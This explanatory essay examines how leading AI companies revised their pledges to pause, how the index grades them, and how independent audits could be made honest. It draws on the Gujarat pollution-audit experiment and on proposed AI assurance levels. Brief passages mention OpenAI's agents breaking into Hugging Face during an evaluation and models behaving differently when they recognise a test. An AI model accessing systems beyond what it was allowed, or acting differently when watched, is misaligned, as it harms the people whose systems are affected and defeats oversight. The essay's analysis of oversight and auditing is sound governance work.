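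The July 2026 edition of the index named OpenAI the leader in Risk Assessment, and in the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The grade gave no warning of this. The index came closer in its written comments, where it urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of its internal models before using them widely rather than afterward. A single incident can't show that the grades are worthless, but in this case the comments would have told readers more than the grade did.

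### How four companies changed their pledges to pause

The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. The texts show that the companies did this in different ways.

Anthropic originally promised in its safety framework to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, points out that a later version left this out. The deletion attracted less attention than later changes, but it matters because a company that hasn't planned its finances for a pause may be unable to afford one.

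Anthropic's 2025 policy still committed it to pause if it lacked the safeguards that a model required. It also contained an exception. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In February 2026, Anthropic reversed the default by dropping its general promise to pause and listing situations in which it would. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July version, contains two promises to delay. Both concern models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

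- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. Its two firm promises apply when rivals are either far behind or equally careful, so a pause would put it at relatively little disadvantage. If three companies were closely matched and one was careless, neither promise would apply, even though the temptation to cut corners would be greatest then.

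OpenAI's changes are less visible because its wording leaves more to judgment. The *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, rules out deploying a model at the "High" threshold until its risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a model at the "Critical" threshold, the same condition applies during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the text generally doesn't say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide.

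The revised framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if it confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause stricter than a general exception for competition, but OpenAI's minimum standard still depends on what a less careful company does.

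In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as "recommendations for the industry collectively" and said that adopting them might depend on whether others did too. The reviewers concluded that the company had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. In April 2026, the company revised the framework, adding a new tier of capability levels to track and a stricter security level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the revision an overall improvement but says the framework still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability. A company can evidently strengthen some parts of a framework while leaving itself free to ignore others.

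An overall grade can hide backsliding on specific commitments. Meta's grade rose from D to D+ even though the reviewers found that the company had backslid on its pause commitments. The institute listed Meta's more detailed framework among the company's achievements.

In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for the option of a pause. The institute notes that each would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

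### A security standard that changed before it applied

Anthropic also narrowed a security promise shortly before having to keep it. The company had set a standard for protecting the weights of models that might help someone make a biological weapon. On May 14, 2025, it revised the standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders and from insiders under pressure from a government. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Claude Opus 4, the company's first model to need that protection, came out later that month.

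Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, criticized the change in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). He presumed that Anthropic could not meet the old standard. He also argued that the exclusion probably covers many employees. In his view, a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to outsiders, because a hacker can take over an employee's account.

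Anthropic explains in the policy's list of changes that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people getting access to an unprotected model. It says a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give them that access, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. The standard also addresses the danger of AI systems that speed up AI research, where the company says the main threat is sabotage by the AI itself.

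A jailbreak may be the likelier route, but this argument doesn't address hacked accounts, which make the number of dishonest employees less important. It also doesn't explain the timing, since Anthropic could have used the same reasoning when it revised the policy in October 2024. The explanation could still be true, but the timing means that an outsider can't treat Anthropic's compliance as evidence that the company met its original standard.

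Other companies have given outsiders less to examine than Anthropic, whose list of changes lets critics dispute the reason it gave. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a list of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

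### The companies' case for flexibility

Anthropic's main argument for dropping its general promise is that catastrophic risk depends on all developers. If one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would become less able to do safety research or influence policy. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

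The argument depends on how much a careful company improves its rivals' conduct. In an invented case, a careful company adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and each of two rivals adds 2 points, for a total of 4.5. If the careful company pauses, its 0.5 points disappear, but the rivals lose the benefit of its research and example. The pause lowers the total to 4.2 if each rival's contribution then rises to 2.1 points, but raises it to 4.8 if each rises to 2.4.

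Nobody has published good estimates of these quantities. Collman and colleagues, reviewing an earlier version of the policy, complained that Anthropic had never made a quantified case that its work reduces risk on balance. The new policy partly addresses this. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk other companies create anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If that is a major reason for the decision, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve it.

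The argument also weakens when every company uses it. Each can cite the others to justify its own exception, so all of them may lower their standards although none wanted to. The reviewers made this objection, warning of a collective race to the bottom. Anthropic answers that governments or independent bodies should set standards for everyone. That would solve the problem, but the answer doesn't cover what a company should do until those standards exist.

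Early thresholds proved hard to apply, which also gives the companies a practical reason to revise their frameworks. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger protections for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. A year later, the company decided that the level of this ability it had originally chosen did not justify those protections. It also found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

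Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has caused more trouble. One version is crossed when AI's own contributions double the pace of AI progress. But AI tools might double researchers' output while other sources of progress shrink, leaving the overall pace unchanged. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that such a case would not cross the threshold, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The question was ambiguous, but Anthropic chose the answer that makes the threshold harder to cross, and an outsider can't tell whether that influenced the decision.

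Rigid rules can make a company less honest. If crossing a threshold automatically forces a pause, staff have a strong incentive to conclude that a model falls just short. A company that is allowed to continue can more easily admit that its model is dangerous. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks. Such an admission would be useful to governments, but it would not protect anyone by itself.

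### Whether a revisable pledge is informative

Critics of these changes often argue that a commitment is informative only if it could bind the company. This argument relies on several premises, some stronger than others.

According to Spence's condition, a signal such as a pledge separates careful companies from careless ones only if it is harder for the careless ones to send.

The next step in the argument is that a lab gives up almost nothing on the day it publishes a promise to pause. This is mostly true. Writing the policy takes some work, but the large sacrifice, pausing, comes only if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, which may be years later.

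A company can avoid the consequences of breaking a promise by rewriting the promise first, as the four companies' revisions show. Even a law that fines companies for violating their own frameworks, as California's does, may have little effect on a company that revises its framework in time.

If this is right, a careless company can publish the same pledge as a careful one without ever facing consequences. Outsiders should therefore give the pledge itself no weight and wait to see whether the company keeps it.

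The usual reply is that public rules expose a company to criticism when it changes them. Critics could document Anthropic's changes because the company had published each version. Whether this is enough depends on how much the criticism harms the company. In an invented example, a reputation for being careful is worth 10 to a company, and there is an even chance that one of its models will reach the threshold. If one does, a careful company would lose 4 by pausing, because its safeguards are nearly ready, and a careless one would lose 60. Each company then either pauses or revises its pledge, whichever loses it less.

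| Cost of revising the pledge | Expected cost to the careful company | Expected cost to the careless company | Who publishes the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3 | Both |
| 30 | 2 | 15 | Only the careful company |
| Revision impossible | 2 | 30 | Only the careful company |

The pledge distinguishes the careful company from the careless one if revising it costs more than 20, so the claim that only a binding commitment can be informative is too strong. When revising costs less, both companies publish the pledge, but it can still become informative later, when their models reach the threshold. The careful company then pauses, because pausing costs it 4 and revising would cost it 6, while the careless one rewrites its policy.

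Even then, a revision doesn't prove carelessness. If pausing would let reckless rivals take the lead, the careful company's loss from a pause might be 40 instead of 4, and both companies would revise. This is essentially Anthropic's account of its own decision. An outsider who accepts it can't conclude from the revision that Anthropic is careless, but also can't take the remaining promises as evidence that Anthropic would stop under pressure.

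Revising its safety policy seems to have done Anthropic only modest harm so far. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now regard every AI company's safety promises as worthless. Yet Anthropic's overall grade in the index was a C+ both before and after the change, and its framework still had the highest grade. The company may have lost trust among employees or officials, which a grade doesn't measure.

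Some of the damage also fell on other companies. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". When one company's revision makes outsiders doubt every company's promises, that company bears only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to avoid it.

Ambiguity about what a company promised makes the promise even less binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy in those terms more than a dozen times. If so, the company gained trust from a stronger promise than it later thought it had made.

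Criticizing companies only for breaking their promises would give them a reason not to make any. DeepSeek and Mistral, for example, have published no safety frameworks, so nobody can criticize them for weakening one. The index avoids this problem by giving low grades to companies without a framework, none of which got better than a D- in that domain.

The reviewers also concluded that stated commitments are an "unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". They based this on reassuring public statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that didn't match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This is evidence of inconsistency, but it doesn't measure safeguards, since a company can lobby against a law and still run a good filter. If the conclusion is right, it also applies to the index's own grades for safety frameworks, which depend heavily on companies'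 commitments.

### What OpenAI did when a model reached the threshold

OpenAI recently faced the situation its framework describes. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at that level.

The threshold had practical effects. Once OpenAI suspected Astra might be Critical, it required monitoring whenever anyone used the model with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also limited Astra's most advanced hacking features to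 a small group of testers.

This is better evidence than the text of the framework, because OpenAI could have avoided some of the expense by deciding that Astra fell short of the Critical level. But the company was already under pressure after the break-in at Hugging Face, and it cites both that incident and Astra's abilities as its reasons for slowing down. Calling a model the first to reach the Critical level also advertises how capable it is.

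Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework now that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The rewrite could correct rules that the incident had shown to be inadequate, or remove rules that had become burdensome. Outsiders can tell which by checking whether the new text still requires safeguards against Critical risks during development and whether it specifies how well they must work.

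Outsiders couldn't even establish whether OpenAI still had its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Promises specific enough to check

Some promises are much easier to check than a promise to minimize risk sufficiently. Anthropic says it will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, so anyone can tell if it misses one. It also promises to share the complete version with at least 200 employees, many of whom could object if the public version were misleading. In July 2026, this second promise replaced a broader one to share the complete version with all regular-clearance staff. Both promises are about process, and a report published on time may still describe weak safeguards.

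Anthropic has made at least one promise about results. It says it will keep its filters against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, whatever its rivals do. If expert testers once needed twenty hours to defeat the filters and later needed only two, using comparable methods, that would be strong evidence that Anthropic had broken this promise.

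OpenAI also gave a precise figure when it described its safeguards for research, internal use and public release on November 18, 2026 (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). One of them is a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. A tester could time this, but the figure doesn't include the time it takes someone to give the instruction. In the Hugging Face incident, the instruction came weeks after the first warning.

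## What independent auditors can add

A tester could time OpenAI's 35-second shutoff only if OpenAI gave them access to its research models. Independent auditors are outsiders who get such access, examine what a company does, and report on it. But companies usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors who want more work a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how to remove that incentive comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

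### Honest audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were apparently not taking all the readings they reported.

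Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied 473 plants, most of them textile factories, and randomly chose about half for a reform that covered the 2009 and 2010 audits. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
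- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

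Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants that had kept the old arrangement, which made it possible to compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

| Pollution readings within the legal limit | Old arrangement | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Assuming auditors never mistook a compliant reading for a violation, about 66 percent of reports that a reading was within the limit were correct under the old arrangement, compared with 92 percent under the new one.

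The false readings also clustered just below the legal limit. For airborne dust, auditors under the old arrangement reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The rechecks found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit. The auditors had apparently written down numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants with reformed audits was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which gave the rest less reason to change. The average difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1 percent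 of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings are genuine because the plants had a history of violations.

Honest audits probably reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to act on them. It had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. An auditor of AI labs could be just as honest and change nothing if nobody has to respond to the findings.

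### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, rechecks and accuracy pay. But it does show that the reform changed how auditors behaved, and did not just replace dishonest auditors with honest ones. Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied.

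Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result because something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that a recent recheck made auditors more accurate at plants under the old arrangement, perhaps because they realized that someone might check them there too.

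Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the reform to depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, rechecks do little, because auditors known for leniency still win business. Without rechecks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or take a bribe. Random assignment is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements. A reform that copied only one of these features might therefore fail.

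The rechecks did not have to be frequent. An auditor who invented readings on ten occasions, each with an independent one-in-five chance of a recheck, would have about an 89 percent chance of being rechecked at least once (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89).

AI safety is harder to audit than wastewater. Pollutants have legal limits and standard measurement methods, and a second engineer can repeat a reading ten days later. Few claims about AI safeguards can be checked so easily, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test. But auditors face the same conflict of interest in both fields, and other industries have mostly left it in place. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

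### Four levels of assurance

An honest auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company shows only part of what it does. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit supports based on how much access the auditor had and how much it relied on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
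|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | One system, over weeks, through an interface that allows filters to be switched on and off; a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Sample logs, computing records, safety documents, past incidents and staff interviews, over months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
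| AAL-3 (high) | Any model, decision or employee, over several years, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 (very high) | All of this plus the hardware, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks | Not yet feasible |

The first two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but would probably miss fraud. AAL-1 is so limited that some other industries would not call it an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI, with AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more,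 and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies, so they could benefit if companies bought more audits. That is a reason for caution about the paper's recommendation that companies buy more. The levels are still useful because an auditor who uses them has to state what the audit accepted without verification.

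An assurance level measures an auditor's confidence in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor with full access could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

### One claim at each level

If an AI company claimed that its filter runs on all traffic, customers and regulators would want to know whether this is true of every product.

In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor sends dangerous requests to one product and sees the company's filter block them. The company describes its other products and signs a statement that the filter covers them too. The auditor can report that the filter works on the product tested, but has only the company's word that it covers the others.

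In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor examines samples of the company's logs, asks engineers in different departments how requests reach the model, and checks that the model under examination is the one customers use. If the filter processed all of 3,000 randomly chosen requests, it probably missed fewer than 0.1 percent of the requests in those logs. But if one large customer's traffic goes through a separate system with its own logs, a sample from the main logs won't include it, and the engineers interviewed may not mention that system.

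AAL-3 would make such a gap much harder to miss, because the auditor could compare the filter's records with the company's computing use. If the company's chips did enough work to answer 100 million requests in a day and the filter recorded 94 million, the auditor would ask what happened to the other 6 million. Continuous monitoring would also reveal whether, a month after the auditor's first check, an engineer turned the filter off for one product. The auditor would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the monitoring.

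AAL-4 is for a company that might be trying to cheat. Tamper-evident records would expose altered logs, several audit teams would work independently, and inspectors could visit data centers unannounced to look for undeclared chips.

Even then, the auditor would have established only that the filter runs, and a filter that blocks almost nothing can also run on all traffic. A higher assurance level makes a claim more believable but doesn't make the claim itself stronger. To learn how much the filter stops, the auditor would need to attack it.

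Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be correct about one part of a company and misleading about the whole. The auditor may examine the company's safest product while a riskier one goes unexamined. A product may change after the audit because someone gives the model a new tool or relaxes a threshold. Or the public interface may be well defended while a thief can reach the model's weights through the company's research computers. They therefore want auditors to assess whole companies, including how managers make decisions, and not just individual models.

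### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls work, and form a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, turning these steps into law may make sense over time.

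The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when a government task force met with the six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
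| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with them, and all six companies have promised to do so, so hiring auditors will hardly distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

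The companies will also hire their auditors a month before they have to set the standards for the controls. These standards are internal, so an auditor may end up checking whether a company follows rules it wrote itself. The controls are at least relevant to recent failures. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents accessed systems in this way at Hugging Face.

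In its treatment of auditors, the accord looks more like Gujarat's old arrangement than the reformed one:

| | Gujarat, old arrangement | Gujarat, reformed | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The company, as the one hiring |
| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | A committee of the company's board |
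| Unannounced rechecks | None in normal use | A fifth of readings | None among the dated commitments |

The dated commitments also don't specify what access the auditors will get or whether they may publish their findings. These terms will reveal more than the hiring does. An auditor with either a few weeks' use of a public product or years of access to internal logs could satisfy the accord. Brundage and colleagues found in January that companies usually negotiate such terms in confidential contracts and sometimes don't name the evaluator, though OpenAI had published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers.

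The accord could still improve on earlier practice because it covers all four companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, but Meta and xAI had used them less consistently. A board that receives a critical report will also find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the problems. Because the accord is voluntary, the board will decide whether to fix them.

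### Embedded evaluators and state laws

At the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "the mechanism, how we address those risks is still under discussion" (Rugaber and colleagues). Earlier that month, he had proposed embedding evaluators within AI companies as one such mechanism.

The main advantage of embedding is access. Evaluators who work at the company every day can see how staff respond to an ordinary alert, and the company can't easily prepare for them as it would for a visit. They might also have heard about the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026, weeks before it mattered. But embedding doesn't determine who chooses or pays the evaluators, or whether they may publish. If the company can dismiss them, they have the same reason to be lenient that Gujarat's auditors had. If a government or a central fund employs them and they can report to a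 regulator, they are much closer to the reformed arrangement.

Daily contact also has a disadvantage. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so the results don't show whether good incentives would be enough for auditors who work alongside a lab's engineers every day.

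Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's Senate Bill 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. This largely avoids the question of who hires a private auditor, because the state does the checking. But the state needs people who can do this, and Singer and colleagues say California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Until it does, outsiders will mostly have the companies' own documents, which have the same weakness as evidence that they have in published grades.

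California also has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be and how to sort through incident reports, and these choices affect what anyone can verify. An auditor can verify a claim that a filter covers every product, but not a claim that the company takes misuse seriously. Brundage and colleagues observe that most existing assessments measure models rather than verify companies' claims, partly because the claims are too vague to verify.

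Illinois has gone further. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the state's July 2026 law, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028. Unlike a voluntary accord, the law doesn't let developers skip the audit. But Gujarat's old audits were also compulsory and done by outside firms. The Illinois audits will therefore be much more informative if companies can't choose a lenient auditor and the auditor can publish a critical conclusion without the company's permission.

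Annual audits may miss models released between them. Brundage and colleagues consider yearly or half-yearly reviews suitable for things that change slowly, such as how a company assigns responsibility. They want new releases and serious incidents to trigger extra reviews, and they want products that change daily to be monitored automatically. They also propose that a favorable finding lapse when the facts behind it change.

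### Checks without warning

Both groups of plants in Gujarat knew in advance when their auditor was coming, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls only for that day. The unannounced rechecks made this tactic less useful. AI companies could prepare for an annual audit in the same way, for example by clearing a backlog of unread alerts the week before.

The assurance levels include regular unannounced inspections only at AAL-4, the most demanding level. That makes sense for inspections meant to find hidden data centers. But the rechecks in Gujarat used ordinary instruments and an ordinary visit, which suggests that unannounced inspections can be useful long before the technology for AAL-4 exists.

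Auditors of misuse defenses need secrecy for another reason. A company that knows which accounts belong to its auditors can treat them differently, even by accident, such as by exempting them from limits that would stop a real customer. An auditor who uses an ordinary account avoids this but may break the company's terms of service, and could lose the account or face a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith testers who report weaknesses responsibly and don't misuse what they find. Companies could also give written permission without waiting for a new law. This permission is better evidence of a company's confidence than another invitation to a scheduled test, because the company accepts a risk of embarrassment that it could easily have avoided.

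### Auditors who depend on the companies

Critics of private auditing worry about capture, meaning that auditors come to serve the companies they examine. In AI this can happen even when the companies don't pay their evaluators, because evaluators depend on the companies for access to the next model. METR's investigators acknowledged this pressure in their report on the Hugging Face incident.

The small number of companies makes the problem worse. Other professions treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than about 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. An AI auditor that worked only for the six companies in the accord, and charged them equally, would get about 17 percent of its fees from each. It could lower that share by taking on other clients. Selling consulting services to the same companies would create a new conflict of interest. Many AI experts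 also own shares in the companies, often from working there.

Auditors could be paid by insurers, through an industry levy or from a pool run by a regulator, rather than by the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues find the case for insurers and regulators especially strong, but don't recommend a particular model because there is so little evidence. Gujarat's reform provides some, though central payment was only one part of it.

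Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and a lottery is less effective when only a handful of organizations can do the work. But even with three candidates, a lottery would prevent a company from dismissing an auditor over a critical report. The company could still try to discourage all three, so the auditors would also need a guaranteed right of access.

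Auditing reforms after scandals have not usually gone this far. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it, and companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar oversight board for AI, which could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Gujarat results suggest that such a board would achieve more if it could also repeat some of the auditors' work, as the engineers did. Under Gujarat's old rules, auditors could already lose their certification for dishonesty, but this had not kept them honest.

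### What a company may keep secret

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information, such as how they protect their model weights. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. Publishing the questions from a test of what models know about biological weapons could spread dangerous knowledge and let developers train models to pass it. Companies also have ordinary trade secrets, which could reach rivals that use the same auditor.

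But a company can cite the same reasons to remove a finding that merely embarrasses it. Readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a password system or a failed test.

An auditor who has read the complete report can help when the public version is redacted. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version to the board and, where appropriate, to regulators, while the company publishes a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. METR has already done something similar by reading an unredacted safety document and stating publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Outsiders then have to trust the auditor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the auditor is independent. Answering the objection about redaction therefore depends partly on answering the one about capture.

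An auditor can usually disclose who paid for the audit, which products it covered, which assurance level it reached and which requests for access the company refused, without explaining how any safeguard works. In financial auditing, an unjustified refusal of access counts against the company. If AI auditors followed the same practice, a company would gain less by hiding its worst system from them.

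Other industries also have ways to share secrets safely. Before a merger, companies often let a separate team study confidential records in a controlled environment, and keep that team out of decisions where it could misuse the information. AI auditors could similarly work on the company's premises or on monitored computers. A secure environment can also protect the auditor by preventing the company from watching the tests and training its next model on them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out software and hardware for this mutual protection, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

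Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to keep auditors out, even though it is a good reason not to publish everything. The need for secrecy also depends on what the auditor reports. Confirming that a filter covers every product gives an attacker little help, but an auditor who finds a product without a filter should probably wait to name it until the company has fixed the problem.

### Standards and experts

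Unlike financial auditors, who have detailed rules for judging whether accounts are accurate, AI auditors have no generally accepted criteria for adequate safety. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same company and disagree, and a company could look for the auditor with the most convenient standard. A group of evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its initial standard, AEF-1, covers topics including independence, access and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. The standard makes audits easier to compare, but it doesn't define adequate safety.

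Auditors can begin by checking whether companies keep their own promises. This requires no agreement about acceptable risk, and it would expose, for example, a promised filter that covers only half of a company's products. But it would also reward companies for promising little, so auditors would eventually need an outside standard. Writing that standard too early is risky because companies may optimize for the checklist, and AI can change in months while standards often take years to revise. Brundage and colleagues suggest fixing an audit's goals while letting auditors update their methods.

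The shortage of experts may be the hardest objection to answer quickly. In January 2026, probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of the most capable AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Evaluators typically had a few weeks for an assessment, and sometimes only days. They also lost time to technical problems, such as models that changed partway through a test and strict limits on the number of requests.

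Money is a smaller obstacle. An AAL-2 audit is estimated to cost at least $1 million, so auditing all six companies in the accord would cost at least $6 million, while the technology companies at the White House signing are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and other infrastructure. But a sudden requirement for many audits could encourage auditors to produce poor ones. Universities have many researchers with suitable technical skills, and established security and accounting firms could handle parts of the work under a specialist's direction. Training and accrediting them takes time, so for the next year or two, a few thorough audits of the leading companies would probably be more useful than shallow audits of every company.
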